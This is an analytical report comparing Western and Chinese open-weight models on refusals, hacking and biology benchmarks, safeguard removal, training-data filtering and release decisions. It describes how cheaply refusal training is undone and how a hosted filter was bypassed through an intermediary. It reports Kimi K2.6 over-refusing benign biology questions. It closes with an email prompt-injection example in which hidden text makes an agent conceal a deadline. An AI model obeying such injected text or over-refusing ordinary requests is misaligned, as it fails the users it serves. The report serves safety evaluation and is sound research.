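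Kimi K2.6's refusals of harmful biology prompts are little evidence of safety, because it also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts. It was rejecting biology questions in general and failed to distinguish dangerous ones from a student's. Llama, Mistral Large 3 and the two DeepSeek models also failed to make this distinction, but they answered nearly everything. On biology, then, Llama's and Mistral's refusals would have given users no more protection than DeepSeek's.

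The Kimi figure is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's July tests. CAISI tested Kimi K2.6 too and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models. If Kimi had refused nearly all biology questions, GLM-5.2 could hardly have answered fewer. The two sets of questions differ, and how the testers accessed the model may also matter.

Testing a Chinese model through its developer's service can make the open weights look safer than they are. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 finance questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own programming interface, but answered all 20 when the researchers sent them to Moonshot through an intermediary. The refusals seem to have come from a filter around the model rather than from the weights. CAISI, which ran the weights itself, also warns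 that tests through the Chinese companies' interfaces could give different results.

On *ELBench*, a benchmark for AI models in education, Chinese models led in refusing harmful requests, but their lead partly disappeared under adversarial prompts. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 requests that a model should decline in a school setting and took 100 adversarial prompts from an earlier benchmark. Most of the team works at universities and laboratories in Shanghai.

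| Model | Developer based in | Declined requests it should decline | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark | China | 99.7% | 72.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 94.7% | 43.0% |
| InnoSpark-235B | China | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | China | 61.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 50.4% | 90.2% |
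| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 42.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 39.5% | 100% |

Four of the six Chinese models refused 94.7% to 99.7% of the harmful requests, while the American models refused 39.5% to 50.4%. All nine models answered at least 98% of a separate set of legitimate questions, so the Chinese models were not simply refusing everything.

Much of the gap depends on which requests Jiang and colleagues wanted the models to decline. Some concerned privacy, illegal activity or dangerous instructions, which most countries would consider harmful. Others concerned what the benchmark calls region-specific norms, including state governance, "core values", and ethnic and religious content. An American model that answers a question about Chinese politics may fail such an item by doing what its developer intended. Chinese models declined more requests of both kinds, but their lead was 28.9 percentage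 points larger on the region-specific ones (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 38.5).

Under attack, GPT-5.4 rose from last place to a perfect score, tied with ByteDance's Doubao, and Claude came third. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to last place, consistent with what Struppek and colleagues found when they attacked it. So the Chinese open models in ELBench were good at recognising requests they should decline but worse at continuing to refuse when a user pushed back. The first ability may matter more for a school whose pupils sometimes ask something dangerous out of curiosity, but a determined attacker would test the second.

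ELBench includes closed American models but no Western open ones, so it can't show whether Llama or gpt-oss would have refused more than GLM-5.1 in a classroom. It does weaken the general claim that Chinese developers don't train their models to refuse.

### The newest Western models

Nearly all of this evidence predates the Western releases of autumn 2026, such as Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo. None of the comparisons above include Thinking Machines' Inkling models. *RefusalBench* included one of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, which refused less than 7% of benign biology prompts. That is a good sign for researchers, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses dangerous prompts.

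One of the refusal tests in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, with most of the toxic material removed. The American gpt-oss-120b refused 4.3% of the prompts, while eight Chinese models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba each refused between 1.7% and 2.6%. Reflection says Beam's refusal rate falls within the range of other open models.

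Since most of the prompts were harmless, this test mainly measures how often a model refuses requests it should answer. The gap is small in absolute terms, but gpt-oss refused about twice as many prompts as the typical Chinese model. Some of those refusals may have been right, because a few harmful prompts probably remained in the sample.

Reflection reports that Beam complied with fewer harmless requests near dangerous subjects than other models did, and argues from the WildChat results that this caution doesn't extend to everyday use. The caution might come with better refusal of harmful requests, or it might only deny honest users some answers, as Kimi K2.6's refusals in biology did. To find out, an outside tester would have to give Beam and the current Chinese models the same harmful and harmless requests, with no filters on any of them. CAISI already tests Chinese models this way on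 its own servers, and it could download Beam, Muse Spark Open and Ergo as easily as it downloaded GLM-5.2.

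## What difference remains once the safeguards are removed?

As released, some Western open models resist harmful prompts better than Chinese ones. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both scored about 78% on a test of safe behaviour under adversarial prompts, while four Chinese open models scored between 36% and 71%. But this advantage lasts only until someone removes the model's refusals, after which the risk depends on how capable the model is.

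Once the safeguards are removed, Western models have no consistent safety advantage. The Chinese model Kimi K3 is the most capable at biology of the open models compared below, but small Western models are more capable at it than a Chinese model of similar size. The main government tests of open models' hacking ability cover only Chinese models.

### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model learns chemistry, biology and computer code from an enormous amount of text. Its developer then trains it for much less time on how to behave, including which requests to refuse. This later training changes whether the model answers, but removes little of the knowledge it would need to answer. According to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), attackers can undo refusals with little effort "because the underlying capabilities stay in the parameters". Someone who wants help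 with a virus therefore only has to stop the model from refusing.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this kind of safety training shallow and cheap to reverse. It cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly forty times as many parameters, so modifying it would presumably cost much more. The higher cost is weak protection, though, because one person could pay it and share the modified model with everyone else.

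*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested how Meta's Llama 3 models, from the US, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from China, responded to open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks before and after their safeguards were removed. On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much more often than the other Llama models even with its safeguards in place.

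Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. Qwen showed a similar pattern. Some modified models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on harmless trivia questions, but others scored about the same, and an attacker would presumably use one of those.

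To estimate how much useful help a misuser would get, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

In both families, removing the safeguards raised the scores of larger models more. The safeguards had hidden most of the difference between large and small models. For example, if a large model has an accuracy of 0.85 and a small one 0.55, they score about 0.04 and 0.03 when both comply with 5% of requests, but 0.81 and 0.52 when both comply with 95%.

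This is a crude measure. The multiple-choice questions are themselves harmless, and a model that answers them well might still do badly on a real attack. Two model families from 2024 are also limited evidence for a general rule.

By the same arithmetic, removing the safeguards could reverse a safety ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Western model has an accuracy of 0.8 and complies with 10% of harmful requests, while a Chinese model has an accuracy of 0.6 and complies with 50%. As released, they score 0.08 and 0.30, so the Chinese model looks almost four times as dangerous. If someone raises both compliance rates to 95%, the scores become 0.76 and 0.57, and the Western model is more dangerous.

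Government testers acknowledge this limit on refusal tests. CAISI calls its refusal results for GLM-5.2 "a lower bound" because they measure "the ease of misusing model capabilities through prompting alone". It did not test any model with its trained refusals removed. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the Western developer Thinking Machines, says that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard for any open-weight release, including the company's own.

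The harm a determined misuser can do therefore depends on the most capable open model they can get and run, wherever it comes from.

### How well open models hack

Removing GLM-5.2's safeguards probably wouldn't raise its scores on CAISI's hacking tests much, because the model refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals.

Those tasks came from ExploitBench, which covers 41 browser flaws in all. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running code of its choice on the target. Two weeks after CAISI's report, the American and British institutes used the benchmark again in a joint test of Kimi K3. The table combines CAISI's figures with those from the joint test, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

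| Model | Weights | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report | Joint test of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open, Chinese | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open, Chinese | – | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, American | 38.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, American | 40.7% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, American | 57.2% | – |
| Leading US models (average) | Closed, American | – | 76.2% |

Both sets of scores for the American models come from versions without system-level safeguards. The gap was widest at the last stage. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

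UK AISI and CAISI also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

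After one success in ten tries, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker may not need a reliable model. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

A real network might not allow ten attempts, because the simulated one had no active defenders and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. This does not show that it can hack companies in general, but many real organisations are small and weakly defended.

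Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that one attempt on this network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's low price is less alarming because its model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, based on two results. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI cautions that the gap could change, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI has measured, and open models may not repeat them as quickly.

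In a separate evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but that figure covers mathematics, science and software as well as hacking. On a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI estimated the model's score at 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, and below GPT-5.5's 71%.

The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than its general ability would predict. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would get few examples of advanced hacking. This explanation is a conjecture and depends on the accusation being true. If the explanation is right, the filters on closed American models also limit what Chinese open models learn.

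### The missing Western scores

None of these government comparisons includes a Western open model, so the evidence on how well they hack is indirect.

Some of the evidence comes from the testing firm Irregular. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which often managed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in the suite. Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers a closed relative of Meta's Muse Spark Open. The closed model solved one multi-stage challenge but often lost track of what it was doing between stages. If the challenges were of similar difficulty, it was ahead of GLM-5.2. Muse Spark Open may perform differently.

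Thinking Machines tested its own model more directly, by training versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and running them on tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reports that these versions offered attackers no new help and were comparable to existing open models. An outside organisation, FAR.AI, also looked for dangerous abilities in these areas before the release. Thinking Machines says none of its outside testers found abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open models.

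Coding scores give a rough check on that conclusion. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Thinking Machines reports 63.8% for Inkling and 56.4% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, both Western models. Among Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 64%, Kimi K2.6 71.3% and GLM-5.2 82.7%. If hacking ability follows coding ability, the best Western open models of July 2026 were roughly as capable of hacking as DeepSeek V4 Pro and much less capable than GLM-5.2.

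That gap has since narrowed. By Amazon's own figures, its Ergo model is less than four points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Ergo may already be better at hacking, because coding ability is an imperfect guide to hacking ability, as Kimi K3 shows, and Moonshot says it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training. Running ExploitBench on both models would largely settle the question.

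### Biology

NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a page documenting Meta's small open model, gives scores for two Western and two Chinese open models on the same biology tests. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives results for closed American models on those tests. The table shows four of the tests, which cover virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and laboratory protocols.

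| Model | Weights | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | Lab protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open, Chinese | 48.0% | 59.6% | 58.9% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open, American | 43.5% | 54.0% | 50.6% | 75.8% |
| Muse Glimmer | Open, American | 37.0% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open, Chinese | 33.7% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 69.1% |
| Muse Spark | Closed, American | 49.7% | 55.7% | 54.4% | 87.3% |
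| GPT-5.4 | Closed, American | 49.5% | 63.0% | 51.9% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed, American | 46.9% | 64.3% | 48.0% | 89.9% |

Kimi K3 scored highest of the four open models on every test. It also beat at least one of the three closed models on each test, and all three on molecular biology. It did not show the large deficit here that it showed in hacking. But Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 came out months before Kimi K3, so newer closed models may be further ahead. The scores come from two documents, and differences in how the testers ran the models could account for a few points.

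The order is different among the small models. Gemma 4 beat the Chinese model Qwen3.6 on all four tests, and Muse Glimmer beat it on three. Models of about this size run on a single graphics processor, whereas Kimi K3 needs far more hardware. Someone with one good computer who wanted to misuse a model would therefore have got more biological knowledge from a Western model than from Qwen3.6. Alibaba has since released a newer version of Qwen, which may have changed the order.

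All of these tests measure how well models answer questions. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a difference of a few points on a virology test doesn't establish a difference in risk.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss came closest to measuring the worst case for a Western release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the versions OpenAI had trained for misuse were less capable than o3, one of its closed models. On biology, they matched or marginally exceeded the best open models of the time. The paper concludes that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public. That addition may well be acceptable, but it means that a Western open model trained for misuse was no weaker in biology than its open rivals.

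### Is a weaker model a safer one?

If harm from misuse depends on capability, Western open models are arguably safer because they are less capable. The leading Chinese models still score higher on most general tests, so Beam or Inkling without safeguards should be less useful to an attacker than Kimi without safeguards.

This is probably right about each model on its own, but it doesn't mean that releasing a Western model reduces the risk. A determined attacker can choose among all the open models, so a new one never leaves them less capable than before.

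The comparison has to be made separately for each kind of attack and each budget. A new model that trails Kimi K3.1 Pro overall could still be the best open model for one kind of biology, or the best one that fits on a single processor.

The developers also want to make their models stronger. Meta announced its October release in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and an Amazon model overtook it within seven weeks. A single release could close the three-month lag behind the best Chinese model. An argument for publishing American weights that relies on this lag would fail once the releases succeeded in closing it.

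Western developers could still reduce the risk by holding back their strongest models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met its thresholds for release, but it has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta cited security and performance. Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling on comparable or stronger models already being public, and says that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier. Holding back stronger models limits what a release can add for attackers, but a Chinese developer could adopt the same policy. A developer might also try to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself, so that less of it remains when the refusals are gone.

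Refusals still offer some protection against casual misusers, who may give up when a model declines. That protection weakens as modified copies become easier to find, because using one takes no more skill than using the original.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Defenders need the same capabilities that make a model dangerous, as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 breach showed. Someone investigating an intrusion has to ask the questions an intruder would ask, and a model often can't distinguish the investigator from the intruder.

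Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open weights let defenders build specialised tools. The Next Web mentions Antares, a set of open-weight models from Cisco that search code for vulnerabilities.

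Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His argument is fairly strong, because finding a flaw helps a defender only after someone has written a fix and everyone affected has installed it, while an attacker needs only one system that is still exposed. Thinking Machines, which favours open weights, concedes that capable models could speed up attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems, and treats the net effect as uncertain.

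The strength of the defenders' case depends on what else they can use. OpenAI now offers vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its closed model that is more permissive about security work. If such programmes reach enough people, defenders can have strong models that attackers can't download. Defenders can then use AISI's gap of four to seven months to fix flaws before open models are good enough to exploit them. But a small hospital or a university lab may never get through the vetting, and such organisations often need the help most. For them, a freely available model may be the only one that will do the work, even though attackers have it too.

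None of this favours Western open models over Chinese ones. A Western release would give defenders new abilities only if it were better at security work than the open models they already have, and such a model would give attackers new abilities too. The main exception is organisations that aren't allowed to run Chinese models or don't trust them with their own systems. Even a somewhat weaker Western model would help these organisations without giving attackers new abilities.

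## Can a developer build in safety that survives modification?

Anyone with the weights can undo a model's refusals, so a safeguard lasts only if it limits what the model can do. The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In small experimental models, this withstood far more retraining than earlier methods did, but only for biology and only until someone supplied the missing information. There is no good evidence that it has given Western open models a lasting advantage over Chinese ones. Differences in how developers test models before release and in what they withhold could matter more.

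### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker can't extract it by removing the model's refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without risky biology.

The filter worked in two stages. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, and a program searched all the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained to tell risky biology from ordinary biology, could then review the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms. Even the two-stage version added less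 than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions whose correct answers indicate dangerous knowledge. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

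The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the risky documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this text, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. The models also still lacked the risky knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text, which matters because users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards this way.

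Ten thousand steps is still not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but think that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and material that would really help with a weapon should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. This difficulty would stop most amateurs, but it would be less of an obstacle to a well-funded group, which could then share the modified model.

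The defence fails when the information is in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. An AI agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search the web doesn't need the model to do it, so the model would add little. This is only partly convincing, because reading many papers and working out how they fit together is a large part of what people want an assistant for. But the test required the models to find an answer in the abstract they were given, which is much easier than running a laboratory project from published papers.

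Caution is also warranted because the models were small, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on the full data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise facts that a filter could remove.

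### Two harder cases

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with a less encouraging result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI reused an earlier model's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

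This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. A model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it, so half a dataset may still be enough. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. But the result does mean that OpenAI's filtering isn't enough to show that gpt-oss lacks knowledge of dangerous biology. Likewise, Moonshot's cut to the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't enough to show that the model lacks knowledge of hacking.

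Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge. An AI company can drop virology papers and still sell a good coding assistant, but finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as finding any other bug. Later training can also improve a model's hacking skill. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

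*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended. Filtering GLM-5.2's original training data might have slowed that growth, but the later training could have taught the model much of what the filter had removed.

### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also try to make a finished model hard to modify. In one method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful material produces internal activity unrelated to what it would normally produce, while harmless material still has its usual effect. The model then becomes incoherent when it tries to answer a dangerous question. In another method, latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour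 and trains the model against it.

Such methods have done poorly in independent tests. O'Brien and colleagues cite about ten studies in which researchers undid them, typically with dozens or hundreds of training examples. Two separate teams found that TAR, which trains a model against a simulated attacker, withstood fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their own circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the models quickly lost their protection, probably because they still had the knowledge, as models trained to refuse do.

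Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, helped models resist answering the biology questions even when the answer was in the prompt. Models with both defences held up best against most attacks. But every defence, including the combined one, failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it a passage containing the answer. Anyone who can download a model can do both, so this is the attack that matters most for open weights.

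*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) argues that it is too early to dismiss such techniques and calls for more investment in them. That is a reasonable case for research, but it gives developers no reason to rely on the techniques in a release today.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent modification can at least find out what modification would achieve, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to use a web browser on biology problems, some of which they had built with experts, and to solve hacking challenges in a terminal.

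For biology, they compared the modified model with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against the Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
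| Troubleshooting experiments | Significantly better than all three |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3. The modified gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the first four tests, by one point. It did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols and worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, as released, came close to the modified gpt-oss.

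The comparison was tilted against OpenAI's own model because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models for misuse or give them the same tools. They say they therefore underestimate what those models could do in the worst case. With equal treatment, gpt-oss's lead would probably have shrunk and might have disappeared. Although OpenAI was judging its own product, the conclusion that the release added little risk in biology is well supported for August 2025. That conclusion doesn't mean gpt-oss was safer than its Chinese rivals.

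The argument also gets weaker over time, because the standard of "little more dangerous than what is already public" shifts with every release. Özcan and colleagues call it "a moving target". If each new model added two points to the best open score on a test of dangerous capabilities, for example, every developer could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, yet ten releases would raise the score by twenty points. In practice, the standard has moved quickly. In 2025 OpenAI needed to show only that gpt-oss was no great advance on models like R1-0528. By June 2026 the best open model was probably GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. A developer who used OpenAI's reasoning that summer could have justified releasing a model much stronger than gpt-oss.

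Worst-case tests can also go out of date, because training methods improve. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for about two months when Z.ai announced the results of further training on the same base model. Few outsiders could have matched that training, but a test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have shown how much a skilled team could improve it. The tester has to be about as good at training models as the best future attacker. OpenAI may have met that standard in 2025, but a small startup that releases a large model may not.

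### Holding the weights back

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and said it would delay the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reported that selected security partners would get access in controlled environments in the meantime. In its launch post, quoted on the site traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks". A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release before, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). (Concordia and Z.ai have worked together on a risk framework, so this is not a detached observer.)

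Z.ai's own figures explain the concern.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (closed) | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building browser exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (of 869 tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the best closed models at finding flaws. It was still well behind them at exploiting the flaws, but far ahead of Kimi K3.

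KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. The licence unusually requires any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model. That could affect the large American cloud companies, but it won't stop a criminal. Hardware is more of an obstacle, because the full model takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, although a compressed version of 467 gigabytes barely fits on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000.

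Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. The model card reports cyber scores at length but gives no results for the new protections, and KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai may have made the model somewhat harder to misuse, but misuse evidently still wasn't hard, since Fasano and colleagues could usually get past its safeguards with simple techniques a month later.

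The delay could still have helped defenders if Z.ai's partners used the two weeks to find and repair flaws. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for free-software maintainers. But the two weeks added only about a tenth to the lag in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to trusted partners. Fasano and colleagues write that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before models of similar ability reached the public.

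Later tests confirmed that the released model was dangerous. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

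Nathan Lambert noted on October 6, five weeks after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He sees this as a reason not to ban open models. It does count against the most alarming predictions, but five weeks is a short time, and investigators will often be unable to tell which model an intruder ran on a private machine. Researchers at Dream did find in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

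### Who does any of this?

Western and Chinese developers say they filter their training data, but outsiders can check very little of this. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it worked. OpenAI has since published a comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, which showed no clear effect from filtering. Moonshot's cut to its hacking data is the most direct attempt at filtering by a Chinese developer. If the effect of that cut survives retraining, a Chinese model would have the lasting safety advantage on hacking.

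Some Western developers have a better record on worst-case testing than Chinese ones. OpenAI set the example with gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines followed in 2026 with similar tests of Inkling. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. But *Beyond the Binary* criticised Meta and Mistral on similar grounds that summer. Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral had published only a framework for moderating users' input, with no further testing of capabilities.

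A test protects the public only if the developer would act on a bad result. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more testing and got reassuring results, as Thinking Machines later did for Inkling, so neither release shows what the company would have done after a bad result. Z.ai got a worrying result, waited two weeks, and published the weights. Meta has so far kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed, partly for security reasons. These examples cover only one decision per company, and commercial motives also play a part, since a company can charge more for a model that nobody else can host.

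A lasting safety difference between developers could exist, but the weights they have released don't show one. To find one, a tester would have to retrain a Western and a Chinese model of similar ability on the same dangerous material, with the same budget, and see whether one stayed less capable. The record does suggest a difference in restraint. Z.ai published its most capable hacking model within two weeks of warning about it, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their strongest models to themselves. Withholding those models limits what Western companies add to the danger, but it can't make a Western open model safer than the Chinese one an attacker can already download. That restraint would also weaken if those companies released stronger weights to compete.

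## Are Western open models safer for the people who deploy them?

An honest company keeps a model's safety training, so the company is still affected by differences between models as released. In 2025 those differences strongly favoured American models over DeepSeek's. The 2026 tests that include both Western and Chinese open models show no consistent Western advantage. In one test, attacks hijacked Google's Gemma nearly seven times as often as Alibaba's Qwen.

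### How an email can hijack an agent

Suppose a user asks an AI email assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. The assistant fetches the inbox, which contains a message about a contract deadline and what looks like an advertisement. Inside the advertisement, a stranger has written an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant obeys, the user sees no unread mail about the contract and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives this example from a public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing.

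The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the fetched emails as one stream of text, and has to work out which instructions come from someone entitled to give them. Ignoring every instruction in an email would not solve the problem, because an agent sometimes has to follow a legitimate one, such as a website's "enter the code we sent you", to finish the job.

### The US government's hijacking tests

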